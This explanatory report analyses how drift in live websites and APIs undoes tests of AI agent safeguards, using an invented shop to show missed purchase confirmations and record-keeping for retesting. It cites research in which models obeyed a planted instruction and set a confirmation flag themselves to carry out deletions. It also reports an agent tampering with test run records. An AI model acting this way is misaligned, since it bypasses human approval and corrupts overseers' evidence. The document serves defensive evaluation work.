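# How changes in live websites and APIs invalidate evaluations of AI agent safeguards

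## Agent safeguards, their evaluations and the changes that undo them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. For example, if a user asks for a kettle under £40, the agent searches shops, compares prices, fills a basket and pays unless something stops it. Some actions are irreversible, meaning the user cannot undo their effects or can do so only with great effort or expense. Payments, permanent deletions and sent messages are the usual examples. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are checks that block an action, pause it or ask a person to confirm it before it takes effect.

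Developers test safeguards before they rely on them. But agents act through websites and APIs that mostly belong to other companies, which keep changing them after the test. Whether a result from March still holds in October depends on what has changed in between, and those companies have little reason to tell the testers about changes such as a moved button.

### How an agent acts

Some agents use web pages made for people. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes an early browser agent that the company trained to work from the image on the screen, using a cursor and keyboard. Other agents read the page's source code or its accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the buttons, boxes and labels on the page. In each case, the model outputs an action on one element, such as clicking a button.

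Agents can also skip the page and use an API (application programming interface), a set of addresses, called endpoints, that accept structured requests from programs. Many agents now reach APIs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which a server offers named tools to an agent. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard's specification, describes the exchange. The agent's host software sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields the tool accepts, with their types and defaults. The model picks a tool and fills in the fields, and the host sends a `tools/call` request with the name and the arguments. The specification allows the list of tools to change over time.

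Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that an ordinary tool call does not identify the description the model worked from or the version of the program that will execute it. The host selects the version separately, sometimes after a person has approved the call. Identical calls can therefore have different effects at different times.

### Where the safeguard sits

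The safeguard belongs between the model's choice of an action and its execution. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes one for browser agents. Its guardrail is a language model that takes the state of the page, the proposed action and a written scale of risk, and labels the action SAFE, LOW or HIGH. HIGH covers actions with significant or irreversible consequences, such as deleting an account or sending an email. When the label reaches a threshold that the user has set, the agent pauses, and the user approves, rejects or revises the action.

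The consequence of the click is not an input to that function, so the guardrail has to predict it from the page and the proposed action. Redesigning the page changes S.

Developers put the check in other places too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes training the agent's own model to ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email. Anthropic passes each tool call in its programming agent Claude Code through a separate classifier. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The MCP specification recommends that applications ask for confirmation on sensitive operations, but leaves it to the applications to do so. Developers can also write rules by hand that match a button's label or an endpoint's address.

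### What an evaluation reports

An evaluation runs the safeguard on a fixed set of cases for which people have already decided the right answer. A miss is a harmful action that the safeguard lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless action that it blocks or interrupts. Recall is the fraction of harmful actions in the set that the safeguard catches, so the miss rate is one minus recall. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of harmless actions that set off false alarms.

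A safeguard with 95% recall still misses 1 risky action in 20, which Zheng and colleagues call intolerable where money or legal commitments are involved. They also describe a typical false alarm, in which their models tended to label a click on "Checkout" as HIGH because of the word on the button, even though the click might not submit an order.

Developers trade false alarms against misses. In Anthropic's figures for an earlier version of its classifier, relayed by gu-log (2026), the first stage alone raised false alarms on 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of a set of real overeager actions. The full pipeline cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That 17% is about nine of only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

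A recall figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm figure, because an agent that asked before every click would never miss an action that needed confirmation. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives Sol, the largest model in the series, confirmation scores of 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for confirmations in general, but the table has no column for needless questions.

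The cases in such a set come from a snapshot, which records the state of pages, APIs, tools and accounts when someone tuned or tested the safeguard. For WebGuard, annotators saved screenshots, the positions of elements and their metadata for 4,939 actions on 193 websites. There are good reasons to freeze the web like this. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark of web agents on successive versions of sites, lists the difficulties of testing against change on the live web: meaningful changes take a long time to arrive, correct answers change, and anti-bot measures interfere with automated runs. But *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), which tests agents on live sites, argues that mock websites offer few designs and that cached copies of real ones restrict where an agent can go.

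A safeguard's recall depends on the cases used to test it as well as on the safeguard itself. Zheng and colleagues' strongest guardrail caught 83.2% of high-risk actions on websites in its training data, 90.2% on new websites of familiar types, and 66.8% on websites from two fields absent from its training data. Its recall therefore fell on new websites only when they were also of an unfamiliar type. None of these websites had changed between training and testing, so the results don't measure the effect of a redesign, but they do show how much recall can vary when the safeguard stays the same.

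### Drift, and an invented shop

Drift is any difference that later appears between the live service and the snapshot. It comes in four kinds: changes to a page's layout or workflow, new versions of endpoints or their removal, new fields, and changed defaults or meanings.

Larkfield is an invented shop that sells household goods. Its payment page has the title "Your order", and a button there labelled "Place order" charges the customer's saved card. Larkfield also has an API. A call to `POST /v1/orders` charges the card. A call to `POST /v1/drafts` saves a basket for later, unless an optional field called `submit` is true, in which case the shop treats the draft as an order. When a caller leaves `submit` out, Larkfield reads it as false. A customer lets a shopping agent fill baskets and save drafts but wants it to ask before it buys anything, so the developer makes the agent ask before it:

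- clicks a button labelled "Place order";
- clicks any button on a page titled "Your order";
- calls `POST /v1/orders`;
- calls `POST /v1/drafts` with `submit` set to true.

These are interface rules, which refer to surface features such as labels, titles and web addresses. The developer tests them on a snapshot with 100 purchases and 400 harmless actions. The rules catch all 100 purchases, a recall of 100%, and interrupt four harmless clicks on "Change address" on the payment page, a false-alarm rate of 1%.

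Then Larkfield redesigns its pages. Each product page gets a "Buy now" button that charges the saved card in one click. Because the button isn't labelled "Place order" and the page isn't titled "Your order", no rule matches and the agent buys without asking. If 30 of every 100 purchases go through that button, recall falls to 70%, even though the safeguard hasn't changed. The redesign also causes false alarms, because Larkfield renames its basket page "Your order" and the agent then asks permission each time it changes a quantity.

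Next, Larkfield opens a new endpoint, `POST /v2/checkout`, and shuts down `POST /v1/orders`. The agent finds the new endpoint in the shop's documentation and uses it, but the rule still applies to the old address, where nobody sends orders any more. Such replacements are routine. MCP itself changed in July 2026, when a revision removed protocol-level sessions and the opening handshake between agent and server, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from the release histories of MCP servers, reports that 32.5% of the servers' initial tools had changed by the latest version and a further 22.1% had been deprecated.

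Even a new optional field can let an agent bypass a safeguard. Suppose Larkfield adds an optional field, `place_at`, to the draft call and turns the draft into an order at the time given there. Every old call still works as before, so a maintainer who checks only that nothing broke will approve the change. But `place_at` is now in the schema the model reads, and the model may well fill it in if the user has said "we need it by Friday". The rule checks only `submit`, so it would miss the resulting order. *SchemaCaps* (2026), a study of tool updates, calls a change compatible if every old call stays valid, and its central point is that a compatible change can still widen the agent's authority.

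The last change leaves the call as it was. Larkfield decides that most customers who save a draft want the goods, so it makes `submit` default to true. The agent sends the same draft call as before, but the call now charges the card. This is a silent change, meaning drift that leaves old calls or clicks working but alters what they do. Kim and Kang found a real example in a tool that creates code repositories, where leaving out one field meant "public" in one version and "private" in the next.

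Using a language model instead of the four brittle rules would help with some of these changes. A model that weighs what a click probably does would very likely stop a click on "Buy now". It would do worse with the changed default, because the call is identical to one it rightly allowed the day before. The safeguard can't detect that change unless it learns about the new default from somewhere outside the call.

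### Why broken tasks are noticed and missed confirmations are not

Drift often breaks ordinary agent tasks, and users notice and report the failures. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable agent procedures, describes how a procedure that clicks an element by its identifier fails when the page changes. API failures are even easier to see, since an MCP server returns an error for an unknown tool or an invalid input. In the MCPEvol-Bench data, the share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks, mainly because of "Bad Request" and "Internal Server Error" responses.

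A missed confirmation produces no error. The call succeeds, the shop returns an order number, and the agent reports that it has finished. The user is usually content too. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. If shoppers behave at all similarly, they would have said yes to nearly every question that drift removes, so the product feels smoother without it. When the order is one they would have rejected, such as one for forty kettles, the card has already been charged by the time they find out.

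Repairs can make this worse. When Larkfield shuts `POST /v1/orders`, the agent's calls fail and users complain, so an engineer points the agent at `POST /v2/checkout`. Orders go through again and the engineer closes the ticket. But the rule still covers only the old address, so the agent can now buy through the API without asking, which it could not do while its calls were failing.

Purchases that the safeguard misses still leave some traces. Larkfield sends a receipt, and the charge appears on a bank statement. A developer who tracks the number of questions per purchase would also see it fall, provided they count purchases from the shop's records. The safeguard's own records omit the purchases it failed to recognise. But these traces appear only after the payment, too late to prevent an irreversible action.

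The developer could also have the agent ask the user about every action that matches none of the rules. Drift would then cause extra questions, which users would notice. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" often enough stop looking closely at what they approve. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their usual prompts, and only 143 refused it. Anthropic has an interest in that result, because the same test favoured the classifier it was about to make the default. Still, each needless question caused by drift weakens a safeguard that depends on people reading the questions.

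### Three questions

One question for anyone who holds an old evaluation is how much a safeguard degrades when the interface beneath it changes. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026) measured the equivalent loss for tasks, and found that programs that extract facts from web pages scored markedly worse on the November 2025 versions of sites than on copies from the early 2010s. A safeguard may degrade by a different amount, because a change can break a task without affecting the safeguard, while a change to a button label, such as "Buy now", can break the safeguard without affecting the task.

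*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, reports that half of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertise to agents, and that two in five had done so silently. A census of advertised tools tends to miss some changes that affect safety, since a default can change while the description stays the same. It also counts many edits to descriptions that have no bearing on safety.

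Retesting may not keep up with such changes. If a developer repeats the test every 90 days and Larkfield changes its default the day after a test, then for the next 89 days the agent can buy without asking. Testing more often shortens that period but costs more, and a test on the live shop has to avoid buying anything.

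## Recording what an evaluation depended on

Suppose a developer tested the shopping agent's four rules in March, and a colleague has to decide in October whether the 100% recall still holds. She can look at Larkfield's current shop, but she also needs to know what it was like in March and which parts of it the result depended on. If nobody recorded that, she can only run the test again.

There is little research on this problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on agent evaluation and related fields by their main concern, and placed only 14 under validity over time. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) offers a template called the Evidence Validity Register. Each entry holds a claim, pointers to the test behind it, the configuration and conditions of that test, its date and uncertainty, an owner, a review date and the changes that would invalidate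 it. Srivastava has applied the register only to an invented refund agent and states that nobody has validated it empirically. Its list of components also omits third-party web pages.

### What to record

**Page captures and dates** expose changes to layout and workflow. If the safeguard reads the page's source code, the developer should save the source and the accessibility tree as well as a screenshot. Prices and pictures on a shop's pages change all the time, so a list of the buttons, with their labels and destinations, makes later comparison easier. The captures should cover every page where the agent could buy something. Larkfield put "Buy now" on its product pages, and a developer who had captured only the payment page, because the rules mention no other, would miss the change.

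Recording the API version and request headers helps the developer detect endpoints that were added or removed after the evaluation. Some APIs set the version from a request header, so the URL alone may not identify it. The developer should also save the list of endpoints in the documentation, so that a later addition such as `POST /v2/checkout` is easy to spot.

**Digests of the tool's schema and description** reveal new fields and any changed default that the schema publishes. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes if any character does. The schema and description need separate digests. *SchemaCaps* tested a scanner, mcp-scan 0.4.2, that computed a digest of only the description and gave no warning when a tool's schema widened. A single digest of the whole definition triggers too many warnings. In the same study, it would have required 2,004 new approvals, 807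 of them for changes to only a title or description. The developer should also keep the full text, because a digest doesn't show what changed.

*Same Name, Different Server* reports that none of the 72,606 version records in the official MCP registry contains these definitions, so the developer has to fetch them from the server on the day of the test. Client software may not keep track of them either. *ETDI* (2025) describes clients that typically don't check a tool's definition again after the user approves it. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) attributes this to the protocol, under which a user consents to a tool's name but not to its content.

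**The server's release and configuration** reveal changes in meaning that leave the schema unchanged. A configuration setting alone is weak evidence. For example, Kim and Kang cite a security advisory for DBHub, a database server whose read-only mode did not prevent writes. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recommends that servers report their version in the opening handshake reply. MCP's July 2026 revision removed that handshake, so testers of newer servers may have to get the release from the package or the operator. They should also record the host address, because 370 servers in the registry census had moved their endpoint to a different host while keeping the same name.

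Recording the **account type, region and language** used in an evaluation helps later readers identify differences between users that they could otherwise mistake for drift. A rule that matches "Place order" won't match the same button in French, and a shop may offer one-click payment only to customers with a saved card.

**The versions of the model and the safeguard** belong in the record, although they are not part of the live service. For a hosted model, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) counts the weights, system prompts, decoding settings, retrieval, filters, caching and routing as part of the configuration. A customer can see few of these, but can record the model's identifier and the date and mark the rest as unknown.

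*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes labeling every field in a record with its source: measured, checked against the running configuration, taken from a signed document, attested by a named owner, or absent. The draft gives the example of a policy that specifies read-only access while the agent's credential can write. A record copied from that policy would be wrong, and without the source nobody could tell why. The "absent" label keeps a later reader from taking a gap as a sign that nothing changed.

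### What the safeguard attaches to

How much each entry matters depends on what the safeguard attaches to. The developer should write down the assumption that connects the safeguard to the harmful action, in a sentence that someone else can check.

| Safeguard attaches to | Example at Larkfield | Assumption whose failure voids the test |
|---|---|---|
| Selector or label | Ask before a click on "Place order" | Every button that buys has this label |
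| URL or endpoint | Ask before `POST /v1/orders` | Every API purchase goes through this address |
| Tool name and arguments | Ask before a draft call with `submit` set to true | Only this value turns a draft into an order |
| A model reading the page | A language model rates the risk of each click | The page shows enough to predict what the click does |
| Resulting state | Hold the order as pending and ask before releasing it | The shop reports the order correctly, before it charges the card |

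Recall depends on these assumptions, while the false-alarm rate depends on their converses, such as the assumption that only the payment page has the title "Your order". That assumption failed when Larkfield gave its basket page the same title.

An assumption can fail while the safeguard still appears to work. Once `POST /v2/checkout` opens, purchases no longer have to go through `POST /v1/orders`. The agent may keep using the old endpoint for months, and the rule may catch every order, but the March result is void from the day the new endpoint opens because it no longer covers everything the agent can do.

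### When nothing matches

The four Larkfield rules fail open, meaning the agent goes ahead if no rule matches. A design that fails closed lists what the agent may do freely, such as searching, filling a basket and saving a draft, and makes it ask before doing anything else. The record must state which design the developer tested, because the same website redesign causes missed risky actions in the first and needless questions in the second.

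Blocking calls by default gives no protection when an API silently changes what a permitted call does. After Larkfield makes `submit` default to true, the agent's draft call is still on the permitted list, but it now makes a purchase.

A model that reads the page will rate almost any click, so it rarely has "nothing to match". But the page may fail to load, or the model may time out or return something that isn't a rating. The developer has to decide and record what happens in those cases.

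*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured such defaults in MCP software. Some servers ask the user to confirm a destructive action by passing a question through the host application, which works only if the host can relay it. Of the 168 sampled tools that asked by default, 38 refused to act when the host couldn't relay the question, 30 went ahead, and 100 accepted, in place of the user's answer, a confirmation flag that the model could set itself. In live trials, models set the flag and carried out 127 of 169 attempted deletions that a planted instruction had asked for, although the instruction never mentioned the flag.

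Test results from a host that relays questions therefore don't carry over to a host that doesn't, and the host's release belongs in the record. Yao and colleagues read source code for the host opencode that supported such questions, but the release they ran did not support them.

They also estimated the effects of stricter defaults. When they paired destructive tools with 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs ran with no enforced human approval. If every application asked for approval unless a tool's annotations declared it read-only or non-destructive, that share would drop to 5.4%, but the share of pairs with harmless tools in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. If the destructive tools themselves had to request approval through the host and refused to run otherwise, nothing would run unapproved, and 71% of the pairs would end in a refusal.

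### How long the result stays valid

Without a rule for interpreting the record, anyone who consults it later has to argue about every difference. Srivastava's rule combines the size of a change with the importance of the component. If the evidence depends critically on a component, a patch to it requires human review, a minor change requires a retest, and a major change invalidates the evidence. Each response is milder for less important components. If the developer declared no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest.

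The difficulty for web agents is that Larkfield doesn't grade its changes for the developer's benefit. Its engineers would probably call the new default for `submit` a patch, since it alters one line. The developer should grade a change by whether it breaks the safeguard's assumption, and by that standard this change is major. Srivastava's rule also doesn't account for small changes that add up, and Srivastava suggests that each organisation set its own limit.

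*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes applying the same idea to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, so that an audit's conclusions hold only while their assumptions do. A certificate could expire after a set period, or someone could keep current records of its assumptions and automatically flag or downgrade it after a material change, pending review. Each certificate would state its conditions, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how the company deploys the system, and define what counts as a material change.

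Brundage and colleagues leave those criteria undefined and acknowledge that AI auditors have no consensus on what should trigger a new certification. Financial auditors, by contrast, have thresholds for materiality. Brundage and colleagues also expect companies to warn auditors of upcoming changes. That makes sense when the audited company makes the changes, but Larkfield is not a party to the evaluation.

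*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, an aviation standard for qualifying software tools. Under DO-330, a change invalidates the earlier approval unless the applicant shows that it doesn't affect what the approval was for. The same default suits a safeguard on payments, so a difference in a critical entry should void the evaluation result until someone explains the difference.

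### The record for the shopping agent

For the March test, the developer could write the following. The dates are illustrative.

| Entry | Value on 3 March 2026 | Source | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 100 of 100 purchases caught; 4 of 400 harmless actions interrupted | Measured | – |
| Pages | Captures and button lists for product, basket and payment pages | Measured | Critical |
| API | Version 1, no version header; purchases possible through `orders` and `drafts` | Shop's documentation | Critical |
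| Draft schema | Digest and full text; `submit` optional | Measured | Critical |
| Draft description | Digest and full text | Measured | Relevant |
| Observed effect | A draft call without `submit` leaves the card uncharged | Measured | Critical |
| Server release | Unknown; Larkfield doesn't publish it | Absent | Critical |
| Account | Personal, UK, English, saved card | Checked in settings | Critical |
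| Model | Identifier and date; provider's filters and routing unknown | Partly absent | Relevant |
| Safeguard | Text of the four rules; allows when none matches | Checked in configuration | Critical |
| Validity | Review by 3 June 2026; expires 3 December 2026 | Developer's decision | – |

The result row gives counts because "100%" alone doesn't show how many cases were tested, and 100 cases can prove only a little. Srivastava gives the standard bound: with no failures in *n* independent trials, the failure rate is below 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*) at confidence *c*. For 100 purchases and 95% confidence, that is about 3%. This holds only if the 100 purchases resemble what the agent does in use, so 100 clicks on the same button would show much less.

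In October the colleague checks each row of the table. "Buy now" appears in the new button list for product pages, so the assumption about labels is false. `POST /v2/checkout` is new in the documentation, and the draft schema's digest has changed because of `place_at`. Any one of these changes invalidates the recall figure. The changed default is harder to detect. If Larkfield publishes the default in its schema, the digest will reflect the change. If the default exists only in the shop's own code, the colleague has to repeat the call and observe its effect, which may mean buying a basket of goods.

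### Certifying a test world that changes during the task

The record above assumes that the shop stays the same during each test run. But a price can rise after the agent reads it and before the agent pays, and a tester may want to include such cases. A failed run is then ambiguous, because the price may have changed before the agent read it or not at all.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that certifies tasks before any model attempts them. In one task, an agent books a clinic appointment. The booking site shows the agent a location, and a later request by the agent triggers an unannounced change to the stored location. Software checks that this change happens only once, after the site has served the old value, and alters nothing else. A scripted run must show that the task can still be completed, and deliberately limited scripts must show that it can expose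 the failure being tested. The scorer must reject corrupted records and accept sound ones. If a check cannot run, EnvOS reports an error and keeps the task out of the evaluation.

The team then freezes the test and records its dependencies in a manifest, which holds digests of 29 paths in the code repository, along with the container images and the requested model identifier. The software will not start a run if the live files no longer match the manifest.

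Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 tasks when the site showed nothing extra before confirmation, in 2 when it showed a reminder with a link to the original record, and in 15 when it showed the current location. The experiment measured task success, not a safeguard, but the same problem affects safeguards that rely on human confirmation. If an agent asks a person to confirm a booking and quotes an outdated location it read earlier, the person approves the wrong details.

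In one challenge to EnvOS's certification, another AI agent altered the records of finished runs. EnvOS accepted 12 of 39 corrupted records as clean and rejected 3 of 16 sound ones, though Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the expected verdicts. They also found 11 defects during development, 7 of them after scoring a run with the faulty code.

EnvOS can compare digests before each run because its test world is a synthetic workplace that the team fully controls. The shopping agent's developer could do the same with a private copy of Larkfield. For the live shop, she has only dated captures, published definitions and the effects she observed on the day of the run.

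## Estimating how often web pages change and setting a retest interval

In the March record, the developer set a review for June, a date she picked by judgement. She could choose a better date if she knew how often Larkfield makes a relevant change, meaning one that breaks an assumption in the record, as the "Buy now" button did. Researchers have measured how often web pages change at all, and how often tasks written for web agents stop working. Both measurements help to bound the number of relevant changes, though neither is a direct count of them.

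### What the large crawls counted

The first measurements came from search engine builders, who have to decide how often to revisit a page. Cho and Garcia-Molina downloaded 720,000 pages from 270 popular servers every day for four months, and counted a page as changed if the checksum of its whole source, including markup, differed. About 40% of the pages changed within a week, and it took 50 days for half of them to change. Half of the .com pages changed within 11 days, but it took the full four months for half of the .gov pages to change. *A Large-Scale Study of the Evolution of Web Pages* (Fetterly, Manasse and colleagues, 2004) summarises that study and reports its own, much larger crawl of 150.8 million pages, repeated weekly from November 2002 to February 2003.

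A checksum detects any difference between two copies of a page. Sun and colleagues fetched 100,000 pages twice in immediate succession and compared the sizes of each page and its embedded images and frames. They found that 40% of the pages had changed. Hardly any of those sites can have been redesigned between fetches, so most of the differences presumably came from things like rotating adverts. A developer who compares captures should therefore fetch each page twice in a row at the start and ignore whatever differs between the two copies.

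Fetterly and colleagues measured how much each page had changed, as well as whether it had. They removed the markup, split the remaining text into overlapping sequences of five words, and divided the number of distinct sequences that two versions shared by the number that appeared in either. By this measure, large pages changed more often and more severely than small ones.

The measure suits a search engine, but it would miss the change that matters at Larkfield. Suppose a product page has 1,000 words and the shop adds a button labelled "Buy now". The two new words break up four of the old sequences and create six new ones, so the similarity is about 99%. If the shop instead makes an existing button charge the card, the similarity is 100%, because the button's destination is in the markup, which the measure ignores. New customer reviews would lower the similarity far more, but all four rules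 would still work. The crawl also skipped pages served over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that shops use for payment pages.

Two older studies looked at links, which are closer to what an agent clicks. Douglis and colleagues examined 17 days of web traffic at AT&T and found changed links on almost 60% of the pages that people had opened more than once. From March to November 1999, Brewington and Cybenko followed pages chosen by topic and found no change in 56% of those they had downloaded at least six times. They recorded modification dates and the number of links, images and tables, so they could have missed some cases where one link replaced another. The samples also differ, and an agent is more likely to visit the kind of page that people keep returning to.

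### Content, structure and workflow

Three kinds of page change affect a safeguard differently. Content changes, such as new prices and reviews, are the most common and rarely affect a rule that matches a label or an address. Structural changes alter the labels, positions or markup of a page's elements, so they can break a rule that relies on any of these. Workflow changes add, remove or reorder the steps of a task. Larkfield's one-click purchase is a workflow change because it removes the payment page that two of the rules depend on.

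*TimeWarp* separates these kinds of change by keeping its tasks and data the same across six versions of each site while the interface varies. For example, a search box moves from the bottom of the page to the top, an icon replaces a labelled button, or a pop-up advert appears. It can't be used to estimate how often sites change, because the versions were chosen to represent different eras of web design. The best evidence for rates of workflow change comes from benchmarks that send agents to live websites and have to be repaired when those sites change.

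### How live benchmarks decay

*Mind2Web* (2023) is a collection of tasks on real websites, with saved copies of the pages and a record of the steps a person took. Two teams later retried samples of its tasks on the live sites.

In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) sampled 780 tasks about a year after the release, excluding any that mentioned specific dates or times. Of these, 96 (12%) no longer applied because a site's content or operation had changed. They discarded another 142 because the wording was unclear or they could not define the essential steps, so those don't count as decay. They made the remaining 542 into a new benchmark and monitored it for three months. In that time, 7 tasks expired, and 11 others were still possible but their recorded steps had changed.

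In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 650 tasks about 22 months after the release and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated recorded steps. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites both results as 12% of tasks expiring within one year and nearly half being outdated within two. The two figures use different definitions, so they aren't good evidence that decay is accelerating. Xue and colleagues' figure includes tasks that an agent can still complete by another route, and they don't report excluding tasks with dates, which expire even if the website never changes.

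Xue and colleagues built *Online-Mind2Web*, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites. According to the log on its dataset page, the maintainers made a few corrections in early April 2025, then replaced 36 tasks on 3 November and 10 more by 2 January 2026. Some of the 36 were on sites with CAPTCHAs, which block automated visitors but don't necessarily change how a purchase works. The dates in the log also mark when the maintainers acted, often after users had complained, rather than when the sites changed.

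Converting these figures to monthly rates makes them comparable. If items break at a constant rate and a share *p* has broken after *t* months, the monthly rate is −ln(1 − *p*)/*t*.

| Items | Period | What counts as broken | Broken | Rate per item per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 tasks, Pan and colleagues | About 12 months | Task no longer applies | 96 (12%) | 1.1% |
| 542 tasks, Pan and colleagues | 3 months | Task no longer applies | 7 (1.3%) | 0.4% |
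| The same 542 tasks | 3 months | As above, or recorded steps changed | 18 (3.3%) | 1.1% |
| 650 tasks, Xue and colleagues | About 22 months | Task invalid or recorded steps outdated | 47% | 2.9% |
| 300 tasks, *Online-Mind2Web* | About 9 months | Maintainers replaced the task | 46 (15%) | 1.9% |

The rates range from 0.4% to 2.9% a month, and much of that range reflects what each team chose to count.

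A benchmark can also avoid some of this decay. *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets 130 long search tasks, most of which don't name a website. It scores only the information that the agent finally reports, so a moved button doesn't invalidate a task. Four months after the release, the team still had to rewrite several tasks that contained fixed time periods. The team publishes no decay rate, and the method wouldn't suit a safeguard on payments, because whether a rule catches a purchase depends on the route the agent takes to make it.

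None of these rates measures how often sites change in ways that affect a safeguard. Pan and colleagues say their benchmark has no tasks that require a login and avoids irreversible actions, which excludes most of the pages a payment safeguard has to watch. The rates are also based on broken tasks, so they would miss a change like "Buy now", which reduced the recall of the Larkfield rules without breaking any tasks.

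### From a rate to an interval

Suppose relevant changes occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per month, and the developer tests every *T* months. Assume also that each test detects any relevant change since the previous test, and that the developer fixes the safeguard immediately. Each test result then stays up to date until the next relevant change.

The probability that no change has arrived by time *t* after a test is e^(−λ*t*), so the probability that the result is outdated by then is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Averaging this from *t* = 0 to *t* = *T* gives the share of time that the developer spends relying on an outdated result:

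1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/(λ*T*)

When λ*T* is small, this is roughly λ*T*/2, because a change is unlikely in any one interval and, when one comes, it falls on average halfway through. At λ = 0.1, or one relevant change every ten months on average, the result is outdated about 5% of the time with monthly tests and about 14% with quarterly tests.

| Rate of relevant changes | Weekly tests | Monthly | Quarterly | Yearly |
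|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 a month (one item, 12% a year) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 0.029 a month (one item, 47% in 22 months) | 0.3% | 1.4% | 4% | 15% |
| 0.1 a month | 1.1% | 5% | 14% | 42% |
| 1.07 a month (any of 100 items, each 12% a year) | 11% | 38% | 70% | 92% |

The last row shows the effect of suite size. If 12% of items break in a year, the first break in a suite of 100 comes about four weeks after a test, on average. With quarterly tests, at least one item is outdated 70% of the time, although any particular item is outdated only 1.6% of the time.

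Which row applies depends on the developer's claim. If she claims that her agent always asks before it buys at any of 100 shops, a redesign that stops it from asking at just one shop makes the claim false. If she claims an average recall across the shops, the same redesign barely changes the average, though it still affects that shop's customers.

To convert a share into a number of purchases, suppose the agent makes 200 purchases a month at Larkfield and a relevant change lets 30% of them go through without confirmation. With λ = 0.1, there would be an average of about eight unconfirmed purchases a month with quarterly tests and about three with monthly tests. In practice, there would be none for many months, then 60 a month from the change until the next test. Customers would have wanted most of these purchases, but the developer can't tell in advance which ones.

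If 5% is the largest share she will accept, λ*T* can be at most about 0.1, so *T* can be at most about 0.1/λ. At λ = 0.1, she should move the June review up to early April.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that every page changes at the same constant rate, but Cho and Garcia-Molina's data don't fit this assumption. If 40% of pages change within a week and all pages have the same rate, half should have changed after nine or ten days. It took 50 days, so some pages must change almost constantly while others stay the same for months.

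Live benchmarks show signs of the same unevenness. At the first year's rate, Pan and colleagues should have lost about 17 of their 542 tasks in the next three months, but they lost 7, plausibly because the tasks on the least stable sites had already gone. According to the *Online-Mind2Web* log, the maintainers updated six tasks in April 2025 and had to replace three of those six on 3 November, compared with 33 of the other 294. Their policy is to keep a replacement on the same website where they can, so some sites probably break tasks more often than others, but six tasks are too few to estimate how much more often.

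An average rate is therefore a poor basis for a single retest interval. Suppose an agent uses ten shops, of which nine have 0.01 relevant changes a month and one has 0.91. At the average rate of 0.1, the formula gives results that are outdated 14% of the time with quarterly tests. The true average across the ten shops is about 8%, but the volatile shop's result is outdated 66% of the time. The developer could test the nine quiet shops every six months and use the saved tests to check the volatile one about every two and a half weeks. With the same total number of tests, results would be outdated about 5% of the time on average, and 21% of the time for the volatile shop.

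Changes also come in clusters. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* cites a finding by Brewington and Cybenko that people modify most pages during US working hours, Monday to Friday. It also notes that designers of search crawlers have commonly assumed that page changes arrive independently at a constant rate. The clustering matters little for a quarterly interval, but it is a reason to run weekly tests on a Friday evening, when the result is most likely to stay valid through the weekend.

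If Larkfield makes twelve relevant changes a year but releases them in two redesigns, the March result can become outdated on only two occasions a year. The developer should therefore enter two a year in the formula, which gives 21% for quarterly tests, instead of twelve, which gives 68%. However, each redesign breaks several assumptions at once, so recall probably falls further each time. Clustering also delays the first break in the suite of 100 items. If a typical redesign breaks four items together, the first break comes after about four months instead of four weeks.

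The largest error would come from counting irrelevant changes in λ. Cho and Garcia-Molina's figure of 40% a week corresponds to 2.2 changes per page per month. With that as λ, keeping the share below 5% would require retesting every day and a half, and nearly all the changes found would be irrelevant, such as new prices. If only one change in 50 is relevant, and relevance doesn't depend on timing, λ falls to 2.2/50, or 0.044 a month, and the interval grows to more than two months. But no published study gives the fraction of changes that are relevant, and comparing pages can't detect a changed default if the page itself stays the same.

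### Estimating the rate for a particular set of shops

The developer is better off counting relevant changes herself. She can regularly capture the pages, the documentation and the effects of test calls, then check whether each difference between captures breaks an assumption in the record. For public pages, she may not need to wait for her own captures to accumulate, because the Internet Archive keeps dated copies of many websites. *TimeWarp* used these copies to rebuild old interfaces. Archived copies won't show her what a logged-in customer sees at checkout, however. If her captures are far apart, several relevant changes may look like one, and she would underestimate the rate.

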